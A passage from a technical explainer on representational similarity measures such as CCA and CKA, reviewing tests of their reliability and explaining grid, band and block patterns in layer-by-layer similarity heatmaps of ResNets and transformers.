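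A flat curve can also mislead, because layers that have stopped changing at one learning rate may not have reached their final representation. Wang and colleagues used PWCCA to measure how far the 56-layer ResNet was from its final state during training on CIFAR-10. The distance for the first group of layers was steady from about epoch 50 to epoch 90, but it dropped again when the training schedule lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Their system therefore unfreezes layers when the learning rate falls.

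## Tests of whether the similarity score can be trusted

### Matching layers across random seeds

Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA together with a test that any similarity index ought to pass. The test compares two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task from different random weights. Because the networks share a structure and a task, the layer of the second network most similar to each layer of the first should be the one at the same depth.

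They trained ten small ten-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each index picked the right layer. They left out the output layer, so random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

| Index | Right layer found |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, better of two versions | 15.1% |
| HSIC (CKA without the division) | 22.2% |
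| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA, narrow RBF kernel | 80.6% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The RBF kernel replaces the dot product of two inputs' activations with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between those activations. A small σ makes the kernel narrow, so only close neighbours count. With a wider kernel, CKA again found the right layer about 99% of the time.

If an index fails this test, a heatmap comparing two networks trained from different seeds has its brightest cells away from the diagonal. A reader would conclude that the networks perform similar computations at different depths, when the index itself produced the pattern.

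Mean CCA did worse than guessing, probably because of layer width. Two layers of random numbers have a mean squared canonical correlation of about p/n, where n is the number of inputs and p is the number of neurons in the wider layer, so wide layers get high scores against any other layer. The first layers of these networks have 16,384 neurons if flattened, and the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so pure noise would score about 0.33. Kornblith and colleagues also tried several cut-offs for SVCCA, but none revealed the layer structure.

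The indexes differed much less on transformers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten English–German translation models and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders on 75,804 tokens. Linear CKA identified the right sublayer between 74% and 96% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer they recorded the activations. The range was 88% to 95% for mean squared CCA and 87% to 96% for PWCCA. Linear CKA did worst after the skip connection, where it scored 73.6% against 95.2% for mean squared CCA. Transformer activations are often recorded at that point, so a ridge one row off the diagonal in a linear CKA heatmap of those activations may be an error of the index.

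All the transformer sublayers had the same width, and there were plenty of inputs, so CCA's poor results on the image networks seem to reflect a problem with wide layers of unequal size more than a general defect. But linear CKA also revealed a checkerboard pattern right after the model rescaled each neuron, in which attention sublayers resembled each other more than they resembled feed-forward sublayers. CCA misses this change because it ignores such rescaling, so its maps before and after that step are identical.

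Anyone who has trained a model from two different random seeds can easily repeat the test, and it's worth doing before drawing strong conclusions from a between-model heatmap.

### Layers with more neurons than inputs

The theorem about wide layers, which Kornblith and colleagues used as an argument against CCA, has a short proof. Let X and Y be two representations of the same n inputs, each with p neurons, where p is at least n and both matrices have rank n. We can add p − n rows to X to make a square, invertible matrix X′, and extend Y to Y′ in the same way. If A = X′⁻¹Y′, then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation give XA = Y.

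An invertible linear map A turns X exactly into Y, so an index unaffected by such maps must give s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any third representation Z. This is true even if X comes from a trained network and Y from an untrained one.

In a CCA heatmap, layers with more neurons than inputs form a uniform square with a score of 1. A map comparing checkpoints with the final network would show these layers as fully converged before training starts. The first check is to compare the number of neurons with the number of inputs. The second is to compute a random baseline with the same dimensions, like the one for the MNIST layers. Averaging each channel over its positions, or using more inputs, can make the score meaningful again.

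### CKA with too few inputs

The theorem doesn't apply to CKA, but the ordinary CKA formula has a related weakness. It gives scores that are too high when there are few inputs relative to neurons.

Two unrelated layers can score above zero because of the diagonals of their Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activations with themselves, so it can't be negative. With p random neurons of variance 1, each diagonal entry is about p, while the other entries scatter around zero with a typical size of √p. When we multiply the Gram matrices of two unrelated layers entry by entry and sum the products over n inputs, the off-diagonal products cancel on average and the diagonal contributes about n·p². A layer's product with itself contains the same n·p² plus about n²·p from the off-diagonal entries. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a score of about p/(p + n).

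Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite a nearly identical approximation, which for two layers of equal width comes to p/(p + n + 1). It gives these scores for pairs of random layers:

| Neurons per layer | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
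| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 290,400 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions than the layer has neurons, so their bias is smaller than these figures, but it can still distort a map. In a convolutional network whose early layers are the widest, the early rows and columns will be too bright. In an epoch-by-epoch map, the layer's width stays fixed, but the background level can drift if the layer's variance spreads over more directions during training.

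Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 neurons. Under the formula for unequal widths, the score should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of neurons increases. Ordinary CKA did rise steeply with width, while a corrected version stayed at zero.

The correction starts by setting the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero. It then centres the matrix with slightly different divisors, so that the missing diagonal doesn't introduce an error of its own. If rᵢ is the sum of row i and t the sum of all entries, both taken after removing the diagonal, then for i ≠ j

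K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

and K̃ᵢᵢ stays at 0. The rest of the CKA calculation is unchanged. The resulting estimate of HSIC is unbiased, so unrelated layers score about zero. Individual scores can be slightly negative, and a colour scale that starts at 0 will hide this.

Murphy and colleagues then used real brain recordings of people looking at photographs. They compared brain regions with the layers of two image networks, one of them an 18-layer ResNet, on 720 images. As a control, they shuffled the rows of the brain data so that each response was paired with the wrong photograph. Shuffling hardly changed the ordinary CKA scores, and for magnetic recordings made with 1,854 images, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal. Corrected CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for brain scans in the right order. Only the corrected scores reproduced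 an older finding that early visual areas best match a network's early layers.

The same shuffle works for any heatmap. If we put the rows of one model's activations in random order and recompute the map, any remaining brightness does not come from the two models responding alike to the same inputs.

Many papers still give the ordinary formula, including *No Free Efficiency* (2026), which takes high similarity among late layers as evidence that those layers refine the representation very little. The ordinary formula is harmless when inputs far outnumber neurons, so a paper that uses it should at least report how many of each it has.

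Memory is one reason people use too few inputs. The activations of one layer with 16,384 neurons on 50,000 images take up over 3 gigabytes, and a map needs every layer. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the memory needed with minibatch CKA, which runs the inputs through in small batches, computes the unbiased HSIC in each batch, averages those values, and then divides the averages to get the score. The unbiased version is essential because, with batches of 256 inputs and 768 neurons per layer, the ordinary formula would give random layers a score of about 0.75, and averaging over more batches wouldn't lower it.

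Even without bias, the scores are stable only with enough inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues varied the number of ImageNet images used to compare pretrained models. Most versions of CKA stabilised at 10,000 images, or ten per class. The version with a narrow RBF kernel needed 30,000, because a score based on close neighbours depends more on which images are in the set. Computing a heatmap separately on each half of the evaluation inputs is an easy way to see how much of its detail is noise.

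### Similarity already present in the inputs

Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will produce similar activations in almost any first layer, trained or not. Two networks can therefore have similar Gram matrices only because both matrices still resemble the Gram matrix of the pixels. Comparing the networks on more inputs doesn't fix this, because the similarity is real even though the networks didn't learn it.

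Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained 18-layer ResNet, then compared their first layers on CIFAR-10 images. The CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained ResNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. But this test used just 20 images and the ordinary formula, so part of the 0.99 must be the bias from too few inputs. Their later experiments are better evidence because they used the full CIFAR-10 test set.

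Their correction subtracts the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs explain. Let K₀ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs. For a layer with Gram matrix K, ordinary least squares gives the multiple of K₀ that fits K best:

α = vec(K₀) · vec(K) / ( vec(K₀) · vec(K₀) )

The corrected matrix, K − αK₀, may have negative eigenvalues, which no true Gram matrix has, so Cui and colleagues remove them before computing CKA as usual. On the 20 images, the score fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected.

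A larger test examined whether 50 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 resembled an ImageNet model more than random networks resembled each other. Ordinary CKA separated nearly all the trained pairs from the random ones in the first two of the networks' eight blocks of layers, and none after that. Corrected CKA separated all of them in the first four blocks and none deeper. How much the correction helped depended on the kind of random network. In an earlier version of the paper, a second comparison used random networks with shuffled weights instead of noise, and ordinary CKA then separated all the pairs in three blocks.

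The benefit was clearest when the inputs differed between comparisons. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and expected it to change more for languages further from English, the largest part of its original training data. The rank correlation with language similarity was −0.23 for ordinary CKA and 0.72 for corrected CKA, though with only four languages this is suggestive at best. When they used CKA between image models to predict which ones would have similar accuracy on corrupted images, the correction only raised the rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145. They consider ordinary CKA adequate for comparing networks on a single dataset.

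The correction can also hide a real change in the layer. In the first section's example of dog and car photographs, suppose the pixels only separate grass from snow, so that K₀ contains just the pattern u₂. Subtracting it leaves every checkpoint with only u₁, the pattern that separates dogs from cars. All the corrected scores are then 1, including the score for A and C, which was 0.22 before the correction. The corrected map would show no change, even though the layer went from grouping photographs by background at A to grouping them by subject at C. If the correction is used to track training at all, it should be shown alongside the ordinary score.

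Confounding by the inputs brightens the corner of a heatmap where early layers are compared with each other. This happens in maps between models and, from the start of training, in maps between a checkpoint and the final model. One way to detect it is to add the raw inputs to the map as an extra layer. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so two layers that are both close to the inputs must also be fairly close to each other. If each layer has a CKA of 0.95 with the pixels, an angle of about 18 degrees, the angle between the two layers is at most about 36 degrees and their CKA is at least 0.8, whatever they have learned.

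Another check is to compare trained networks with untrained ones, though published results differ. Kornblith and colleagues found that the early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, were much more similar to each other than to those of untrained networks. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a network trained on true labels with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers of all three had fairly high CKA, even though their filters looked nothing alike and their activations were not equally useful for training a classifier. Since the result evidently varies between networks, an untrained baseline has to use the architecture under study. It is also worth repeating a map on a second kind of input, because Ciernik and colleagues found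 that similarity between models on one dataset need not carry over to another.

### Moving a few points

Davari and colleagues also found that CKA can collapse when part of the data moves, even if the move makes no difference to the network's output. Start with a centred representation X and make a copy. In the copy, keep a fraction ρ of the inputs where they are, with ρ at most one half, and shift all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

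( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) · ( ‖m‖² / s ) · √D

Here m is the mean activation of the inputs that were not moved, and s is the average squared length of all the activations. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions the representation effectively uses.

CKA falls because the gap between the inputs that moved and those that didn't eventually accounts for almost all the variance in the copy. The copy's Gram matrix then has a single large pattern, which separates the two groups. CKA approaches a limit set by how much that pattern overlaps with the original layer's full Gram matrix.

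A single outlier has the same effect, since moving one point away from the rest amounts to moving the rest away from it. With 10,000 inputs, an average-length outlier and D = 100, the limit is (1/9,999) · 1 · 10, or about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs keep exactly the same positions relative to each other. The outlier has to move a long way to approach this limit, since shifting it by about 32 times the typical activation length lowers the score only to roughly 0.7.

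Davari and colleagues shifted one class in the last hidden layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell quickly towards 0, while a single linear classifier sorted more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the shift. CKA with wider RBF kernels also dropped in a test with two clouds of artificial points. The narrow kernel was unaffected, but it was the weakest version of CKA in the layer-matching test.

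They then changed the weights of a trained network to produce chosen heatmaps. The training objective had one term that kept the outputs close to those of the original network and another that pulled the within-model heatmap towards the target. The original network was 85.9% accurate. Making its first and last layers look highly similar left accuracy at 85.4%, and making all layers look alike left it at 85.5%. They also produced heatmaps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a sword, with accuracy falling by less than one percentage point. In very wide 34-layer ResNets, they replaced the distinctive heatmap pattern with that of a narrow network, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

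To see how the network had done this, Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer along its two largest principal components. Some images from one class had moved far from everything else, much as expected from the theorem, although nothing in the objective required it.

These experiments prove that a network's accuracy doesn't determine its map. They don't establish how often ordinary training produces misleading maps, since ordinary training has no target map. Davari and colleagues say that some of these shifts may not arise in many applications, and they urge most caution with downloaded models whose training is unknown. In a sense, CKA is also right, because it measures the distances between inputs, and those did change. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the network now does something different.

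A map affected this way has a dark row and column for one layer, or in an epoch-by-epoch map, a dark cross at the checkpoint where the outliers appear. If two layers share the same outliers, they instead look nearly identical, so a few inputs can produce block structure. One can check for this by removing the inputs with the longest activations and recomputing the map. A plot of the first two principal components, like the one Davari and colleagues made, will usually show the outliers directly.

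CKA can also be low when no points have moved relative to their class and every feature remains. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes a family of representation pairs that count as aligned under a weak definition of alignment. Their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which approaches 0 as M grows. Checkpoints A and C from the photograph example fit this formula with M = 9, because they have the same features with their sizes swapped. The paper also gives a version of CKA that first removes differences in scale and redundant copies of features, so these pairs score 1. This version restores some of CCA's tolerance for rescaling, but whether scale should count is still disputed.

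### Testing the scores against behaviour

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) evaluates similarity indices by how well they track a network's behaviour. An index should respond to changes in geometry that affect what the network can do (sensitivity) and ignore those that don't (specificity).

The first test used BERT, a language model with 12 hidden layers, trained from different random seeds. According to PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. PWCCA failed on specificity because it was more sensitive to the seed than to depth. CKA did better, and scored the matching layer in another model as closer than layers three steps away in the same model.

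CKA failed a sensitivity test in which Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to predict the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance between the reduced and intact layers exceeded the seed baseline.

| Index | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
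|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier was 80% accurate with the layer intact, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time the CKA score fell below the seed baseline, the classifier had lost more than half of that 30-point advantage.

This happens because CKA depends on the squares of the eigenvalues λ, so small components have almost no effect on the score. When we compare a layer with a copy that lacks some components, CKA is the square root of the ratio of Σλ² over the remaining components to Σλ² over all of them. Suppose ten components have eigenvalue 10 and another 700 have eigenvalue 0.1. The 700 small ones hold 41% of the variance, but deleting all of them leaves a CKA of √(1,000/1,007), or 0.997.

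A layer can therefore look settled in a CKA map while it is still gaining or losing information in its low-variance components. To check, researchers can train a linear classifier, or probe, on each layer at each checkpoint and see whether its accuracy has also levelled off. A probe tests only for information that helps predict its labels, so it is better to use probes for several tasks.

Orthogonal Procrustes, which did fairly well on both tests, is an older method. It rotates one representation to lie as close as possible to the other and measures the distance that remains. For centred X and Y, each scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1, the squared distance is

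d² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖\*

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. CKA squares those singular values before adding them, so large components dominate it more. For checkpoints A and C, ‖XᵀY‖\* is 0.6, between the CKA of 0.22 and the mean CCA of 1. Procrustes shares one blind spot with CKA, since neither registers a rotation of the whole layer.

Ding and colleagues then built a benchmark of 30,480 examples. In each set of representations, they used the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. They computed the rank correlation between every other representation's distance from the reference, as measured by the index, and its difference in accuracy. Procrustes did consistently well. CKA and the CCA methods were weaker on the tests that varied layer depth or deleted components. On one set of models, chosen for how differently they handled unusual inputs, no index did significantly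 better than chance. So a bright between-model map is poor evidence that two models will behave alike on data unlike the evaluation inputs. Similarity of outputs has to be measured separately, and Klabunde and colleagues classify it as a separate kind of measure in their survey.

A larger benchmark followed in 2025. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, assembled 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four rely on models built to differ in a known way:

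- some of the training labels are random
- the training data contain a shortcut that gives away the label
- the models saw different amounts of data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples)
- the layers of one model lie at different distances from each other

The last of these is the most relevant to a within-model map. It requires similarity to fall as layers get further apart, because more transformations separate them. Skip connections can break this rule, so the benchmark controls for them. Without that control, an index may fail the test on an ordinary ResNet or transformer because it correctly reflects the architecture.

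The label test has a similar difficulty. It assumes that models trained with the same proportion of random labels resemble each other more than they resemble models trained with a different proportion. The memorising networks of Morcos and colleagues didn't fit this assumption, at least as measured by PWCCA. Either PWCCA missed a real resemblance between them, or they didn't resemble each other. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues acknowledge that a test of this kind is reliable only if its assumption about which models are alike is correct.

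## Grids, bands and blocks away from the diagonal

A bright cell away from the diagonal of a within-model map means two layers at different depths arrange the inputs in much the same way. This similarity can come from the way the network's layers are connected or from a few odd images among the evaluation inputs. The shape of the bright area narrows down the cause, but confirming it usually takes a further test.

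### Grids from skip connections

The checkerboard in ResNet maps arises because each block only adds an update to its input. Transformers work the same way, and Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, write the step as

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + fᵢ(hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the representation at depth i and fᵢ(hᵢ) is the update. Repeating the step up to some later depth j gives

hⱼ = hᵢ + fᵢ(hᵢ) + fᵢ₊₁(hᵢ₊₁) + … + fⱼ₋₁(hⱼ₋₁)

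The later representation is therefore the earlier one plus everything added in between. How similar the two look depends on how much the later blocks add. Suppose the later updates use neurons that hᵢ leaves empty, and vary over the inputs in patterns unrelated to those of hᵢ. The Gram matrix of hⱼ is then the sum of two Gram matrices that don't overlap, and

CKA(hᵢ, hⱼ) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

where r is the size of the updates' Gram matrix relative to that of hᵢ. If the updates are half as large as hᵢ and spread their variance in the same way, r is ¼ and the score is 0.97. Even if they are as large as hᵢ, the score is 0.71. But an update on its own, before the addition, scores 0 against hᵢ. A map that records every intermediate result alternates between running totals and the insides of blocks, which produces the grid.

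In a 62-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Kornblith and colleagues found that activations recorded after a residual addition resembled each other but not those inside the blocks. Layers were also more similar to each other within a stage, where activations have the same resolution, than across stages.

In a vision transformer, nearly the whole map can be bright. In a comparison of vision transformers with ResNets, Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the vector arriving through each skip connection by the length of the update. This ratio was much higher in the transformer than in a 50-layer ResNet. They then trained transformers with no skip connections in one block. The map split at that block, with very little similarity between the layers before it and those after it. Performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. The split is good evidence that the skip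 connections cause the uniform map, since the rest of the architecture stayed the same.

The heatmap also depends on which tokens are compared. These transformers add a classification token to the image patches and read the label from its final state. In the first half of the network, this token passes through the skip connections with little change while the patches change a lot. The reverse happens in the second half. A map of the classification token should therefore be brightest among the early layers, and a map of the patches among the late ones.

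### Broad and narrow bands

Skip connections carry activations forward neuron by neuron, so the layers of a transformer nearly share a coordinate system. Jiang and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each input's activation vectors in two layers. Unlike CKA, this score would fall if the layers were rotated relative to each other, but the two scores followed the same trend.

Jiang and colleagues' maps have a bright band along the diagonal, and its width depends on the training data. They trained the same small vision transformer, DeiT-S, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, representations changed quickly from layer to layer early in the network, and the later layers formed a broad plateau of high similarity. On ImageNet, the band stayed narrow throughout the network, and the representations of distant layers were almost orthogonal. Both models have the same skip connections,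 so these alone cannot explain the plateau. Jiang and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that the later layers are redundant on the small dataset.

They also prove that similarity rises steadily as two layers get closer, provided that the trained network moves its representations along a shortest path from input to output. Real networks satisfy this condition only approximately, and individual inputs can break the pattern. The same kind of band appears in LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked words over several passes. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) averages the model's CKA maps over selected passes and finds a strong diagonal, with nearby layers more alike than distant ones.

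### Late layers that copy the last one

Plain convolutional networks, which have no skip connections, can also have bright areas far from the diagonal. Kornblith and colleagues made a small plain network deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, but repeating the layers four or eight times lowered it. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, so a large bright square covered the later layers in the heatmap.

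Kornblith and colleagues checked whether those late layers did anything useful by training a separate logistic regression classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy kept rising with depth in the shallower networks, but in the eightfold network it stopped rising less than halfway through the layers. Two different measurements therefore indicate that the late layers added nothing to the classification. ResNets did not have this problem.

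In the same experiments, Kornblith and colleagues found a more benign off-diagonal pattern when they compared networks of different depths. The extra layers of the deeper network matched positions between the layers of the shallower one. The deeper network goes through similar representations over more layers, so the ridge of best matches has a different slope.

### A ResNet against a vision transformer

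The ridge bends further when the architectures differ. Raghu and colleagues compared ResNets with vision transformers, both trained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection. They used unbiased minibatch CKA on 10,240 images at a time, so the bias from too few inputs doesn't explain the result. The lower half of the ResNet matched roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the rest matched about the next third. The top third of the transformer didn't closely resemble any ResNet layer, probably because those layers mainly work on the classification token, which a ResNet lacks.

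In a comparison of ResNet-50 with the transformer ViT-B/32, about 60 ResNet layers corresponded to 25 transformer layers. These counts include normalisation layers and other intermediate results. Recording only each block's output would change the slope of the ridge but not the order of the matches.

One reason for the mismatch is that attention can combine distant parts of an image in the first layer, whereas each convolution covers only a small neighbourhood, so a convolutional network needs many layers to reach as far. To test this, Raghu and colleagues sorted the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) in the transformer's first block by how far apart the patches they combined were. The heads' similarity to early ResNet layers fell steadily as this distance grew.

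With less training data, the ridge can bend the other way. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) reports a case where the transformer needed more layers than before to reach the same representation as the ResNet. That fits another result from Raghu and colleagues, whose larger transformers didn't learn to attend locally in their early layers when trained only on ImageNet. The number of ResNet layers that match one transformer layer can therefore depend on the training data as well as the two architectures.

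### Block structure

In a 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with up to 164 layers, or up to ten times the usual number of channels. The small networks had ordinary checkerboard maps. As the networks got deeper or wider, a long run of consecutive layers, mostly in the last two of the three stages, merged into one bright square, which they called block structure. Skip connections can't explain this pattern, because wide networks without them had it too.

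Whether the square appears depends on the network's size relative to the amount of training data. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and trained on a smaller part of the dataset, the square appeared in narrower and shallower networks. Networks had to be deeper to produce the square on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The square's exact size and position varied between random seeds.

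In the layers that form the square, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance and is nearly the same from layer to layer. A map of the squared cosine between the layers' first principal components looks much like the CKA map. Removing the first component from every layer before computing CKA almost eliminates the square. In networks without block structure, the first component explains little of the variance, and removing it hardly changes the map.

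A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two layers share one direction with eigenvalue 100, and each also has 20 directions with eigenvalue 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other layer. The only overlap comes from the shared direction, so

CKA = (100 · 100) / (100² + 20 · 1²) = 10,000 / 10,020 = 0.998

Without the shared direction, CKA would be 0 because its numerator would be 0. The map shows the layers as almost identical even though they differ in 20 of their 21 directions. Mean CCA, which ignores variance, would be 1/21, or about 0.05. The shared direction holds 83% of each layer's variance in this example. If its eigenvalue were 5, it would hold 20%, and CKA would drop to 0.56.

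The layers inside the square still transform their input, despite their high similarity scores. Nguyen and colleagues checked how often the neurons in these layers were switched off, which is what makes the layers non-linear, and found about the same proportion as elsewhere. But linear classifiers trained on successive layers improved very little inside the square, whereas in networks without block structure they improved from the first layer to the last.

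Nguyen and colleagues then deleted residual blocks one at a time from the end of each stage, leaving the skip connections in place. Deletions from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with block structure but reduced it in networks without. How well a network tolerated the deletions seemed to depend on how large and clear its bright square was. This supports the view that some layers are redundant, at least for classifying these images.

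In between-model maps, layers outside the square resembled the corresponding layers in networks trained from other seeds, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar across seeds. The same was true between wide and deep networks of similar accuracy. Each large network had a different dominant direction, which ran through many of its layers.

### A few inputs with very large activations

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the dominant direction to particular images. They projected every test image onto the first principal component of layers inside the square. A few images, which they call dominant datapoints, had projections orders of magnitude above the median. The same images stood out in layers far apart within the square, which is why the layers share a principal component. Networks without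 block structure had no such group, and the images with the largest projections differed from layer to layer.

A small fraction of the images can dominate a layer. If a typical direction has a variance of 1, and 1% of the images lie 100 units away from the rest along another direction, that direction has a variance of about 99, close to the eigenvalue of 100 in the example above. This is the sensitivity to outliers described in the previous section, with the same outliers present in many layers.

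The dominant images for each network looked alike. In one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, they all had blue backgrounds, while in another trained with a different seed, the backgrounds were white. For networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of tissue scans, the shared feature could be a clear pink background or large dark spots. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that block structure reflects real properties of the images rather than noise, but that the property a given network picks up depends on chance.

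They tested this with artificial images, made by copying the top left pixel of a dominant image across the whole picture. In the network that responded to blue backgrounds, solid blue images produced even larger activations than the original photographs, but solid white ones did not. The other network responded to white but not blue, and neither responded strongly to green. These images contain no object, so the background colour alone must be enough to produce the large activations.

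The most direct test was to remove the dominant images from the evaluation inputs and recompute the map. Removing the top 10% eliminated the square in all three ResNet-164 networks, and in one of them removing the top 1% was enough. The weights were unchanged, so the square depended on a small part of the test set. The number of dominant images varies a lot between networks. In random batches of 128 images, a wide network had 14 and a deep one had 2.

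Changing the kernel doesn't avoid the problem. Nguyen and colleagues tried a cosine kernel and RBF kernels of several widths. The linear kernel gave the strongest squares, but every kernel was sensitive to the dominant images in some way. Removing those images made the large squares disappear under every kernel. The maps also depend on the evaluation dataset. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 kept their block structure on CIFAR-100 images and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but their maps looked very different on tissue scans.

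The removal test takes little work because it uses only the activations that went into the map. If the square remains, it needs another explanation. Even if the square disappears, the layers may still be partly redundant, since the pruning results concern accuracy rather than CKA.

### The same square with different content

Block structure appears very early in training. Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. The first principal component began to explain most of the variance after about 30 training steps. Some structure was visible in the within-model map after one epoch, and the map barely changed after epoch 20.

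The layers inside the square kept changing after it had taken its final shape. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the same checkpoints with the finished network, these layers differed considerably from their final state, especially during the first half of training. The dominant images also kept changing. In a second run with another seed, the square took its final shape slightly later, and the early checkpoints had very low similarity to the last one.

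These results are compatible because a within-model map only compares layers at the same point in training. If all the layers in the square switch from one dominant direction to another together, they still match each other, and the map looks the same. Only a comparison across checkpoints shows the switch. A series of within-model maps therefore can't show when representations stop changing, even if the maps look stable.

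The drop in similarity can also be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues followed one image that was dominant at the end of training in a ResNet-164. Its projection onto the first principal component and its activations were both much smaller at epochs 0, 120 and 240, and the network's representations at those epochs were highly dissimilar from the final ones. A dark map comparing epoch 240 of 300 with the end of training could therefore mean that the network's response to a few images had changed, while most images kept roughly the same positions relative to each other. Recomputing the comparison without the images that dominate at either checkpoint would show whether the change was limited to those images. Maps that follow one layer through time can also have bright squares, but these have to be interpreted differently.

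### Training without the block

If background colour causes the square, making colour less reliable during training should weaken it. Nguyen and colleagues reduced block structure in their large networks by randomly dropping colour channels and changing the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the training images.

They also designed a penalty aimed at the dominant direction itself. During training, they estimated the share of each layer's variance that its first principal component explained, and added this term to the training error:

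penalty = α · max( λ₁ / Σᵢ λᵢ − 0.2, 0 )

Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has no effect while the first component explains less than 20% of the variance. Computing λ₁ exactly at every step would be slow, so they kept a running estimate of the top direction and refined it once per step. They applied the penalty only from the second stage onwards, where the squares usually form.

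This eliminated the squares without lowering accuracy. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, a ResNet-110 went from 94.3% to 94.4%. The gains were larger when there was less data relative to the task. A 224-layer ResNet improved from 74.0% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100, and a 56-layer one trained on 6% of CIFAR-10 improved from 77.8% to 79.2%.

Shake-Shake regularisation and transfer learning had similar effects, though neither was aimed at the first component. Shake-Shake gives each residual block several parallel branches and mixes their outputs in random proportions during training. Transfer learning starts from a network already trained on other data.

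| Change to training | Block structure | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Colour augmentation | Weaker | Not compared |
| Principal-component penalty | Absent | Higher |
| Shake-Shake | Absent at every size tested | Higher |
| Transfer learning | Weaker, but still visible in the largest network | Higher |
| Batches of 16 images instead of 128 | Much weaker, especially in deep networks | Not compared |

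The higher similarity between seeds may partly result from how CKA is calculated. Suppose two networks agree perfectly on 20 directions with eigenvalue 1, but each also has a direction with eigenvalue 100 unrelated to anything in the other. Their CKA is 20/10,020, or 0.002. If training prevents the large directions from forming, CKA rises to 1, even though the networks agree on the same 20 directions as before. A very low seed baseline in large networks therefore may not mean that the networks learned different things about most images. Comparing ordinary networks from different seeds after removing both sets of dominant images would help show how much of the increase reflects greater agreement between the networks.

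The accuracy gains don't prove that block structure is harmful, either. Nguyen and colleagues point out that any change to training has other effects, and that networks generalised well with and without block structure. Their experiments used large networks and small image datasets, so they left state-of-the-art language models as an open question.

### Blocks in vision transformers

Later work has found blocks in many transformers, often using a different similarity measure. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) computed the cosine similarity between each token's activations in every pair of layers. Their maps of a wide range of vision transformers split into a few bright squares along the diagonal. Cosine similarity gives every token equal weight, so a few images with huge activations can't produce these squares the way they do with linear CKA.

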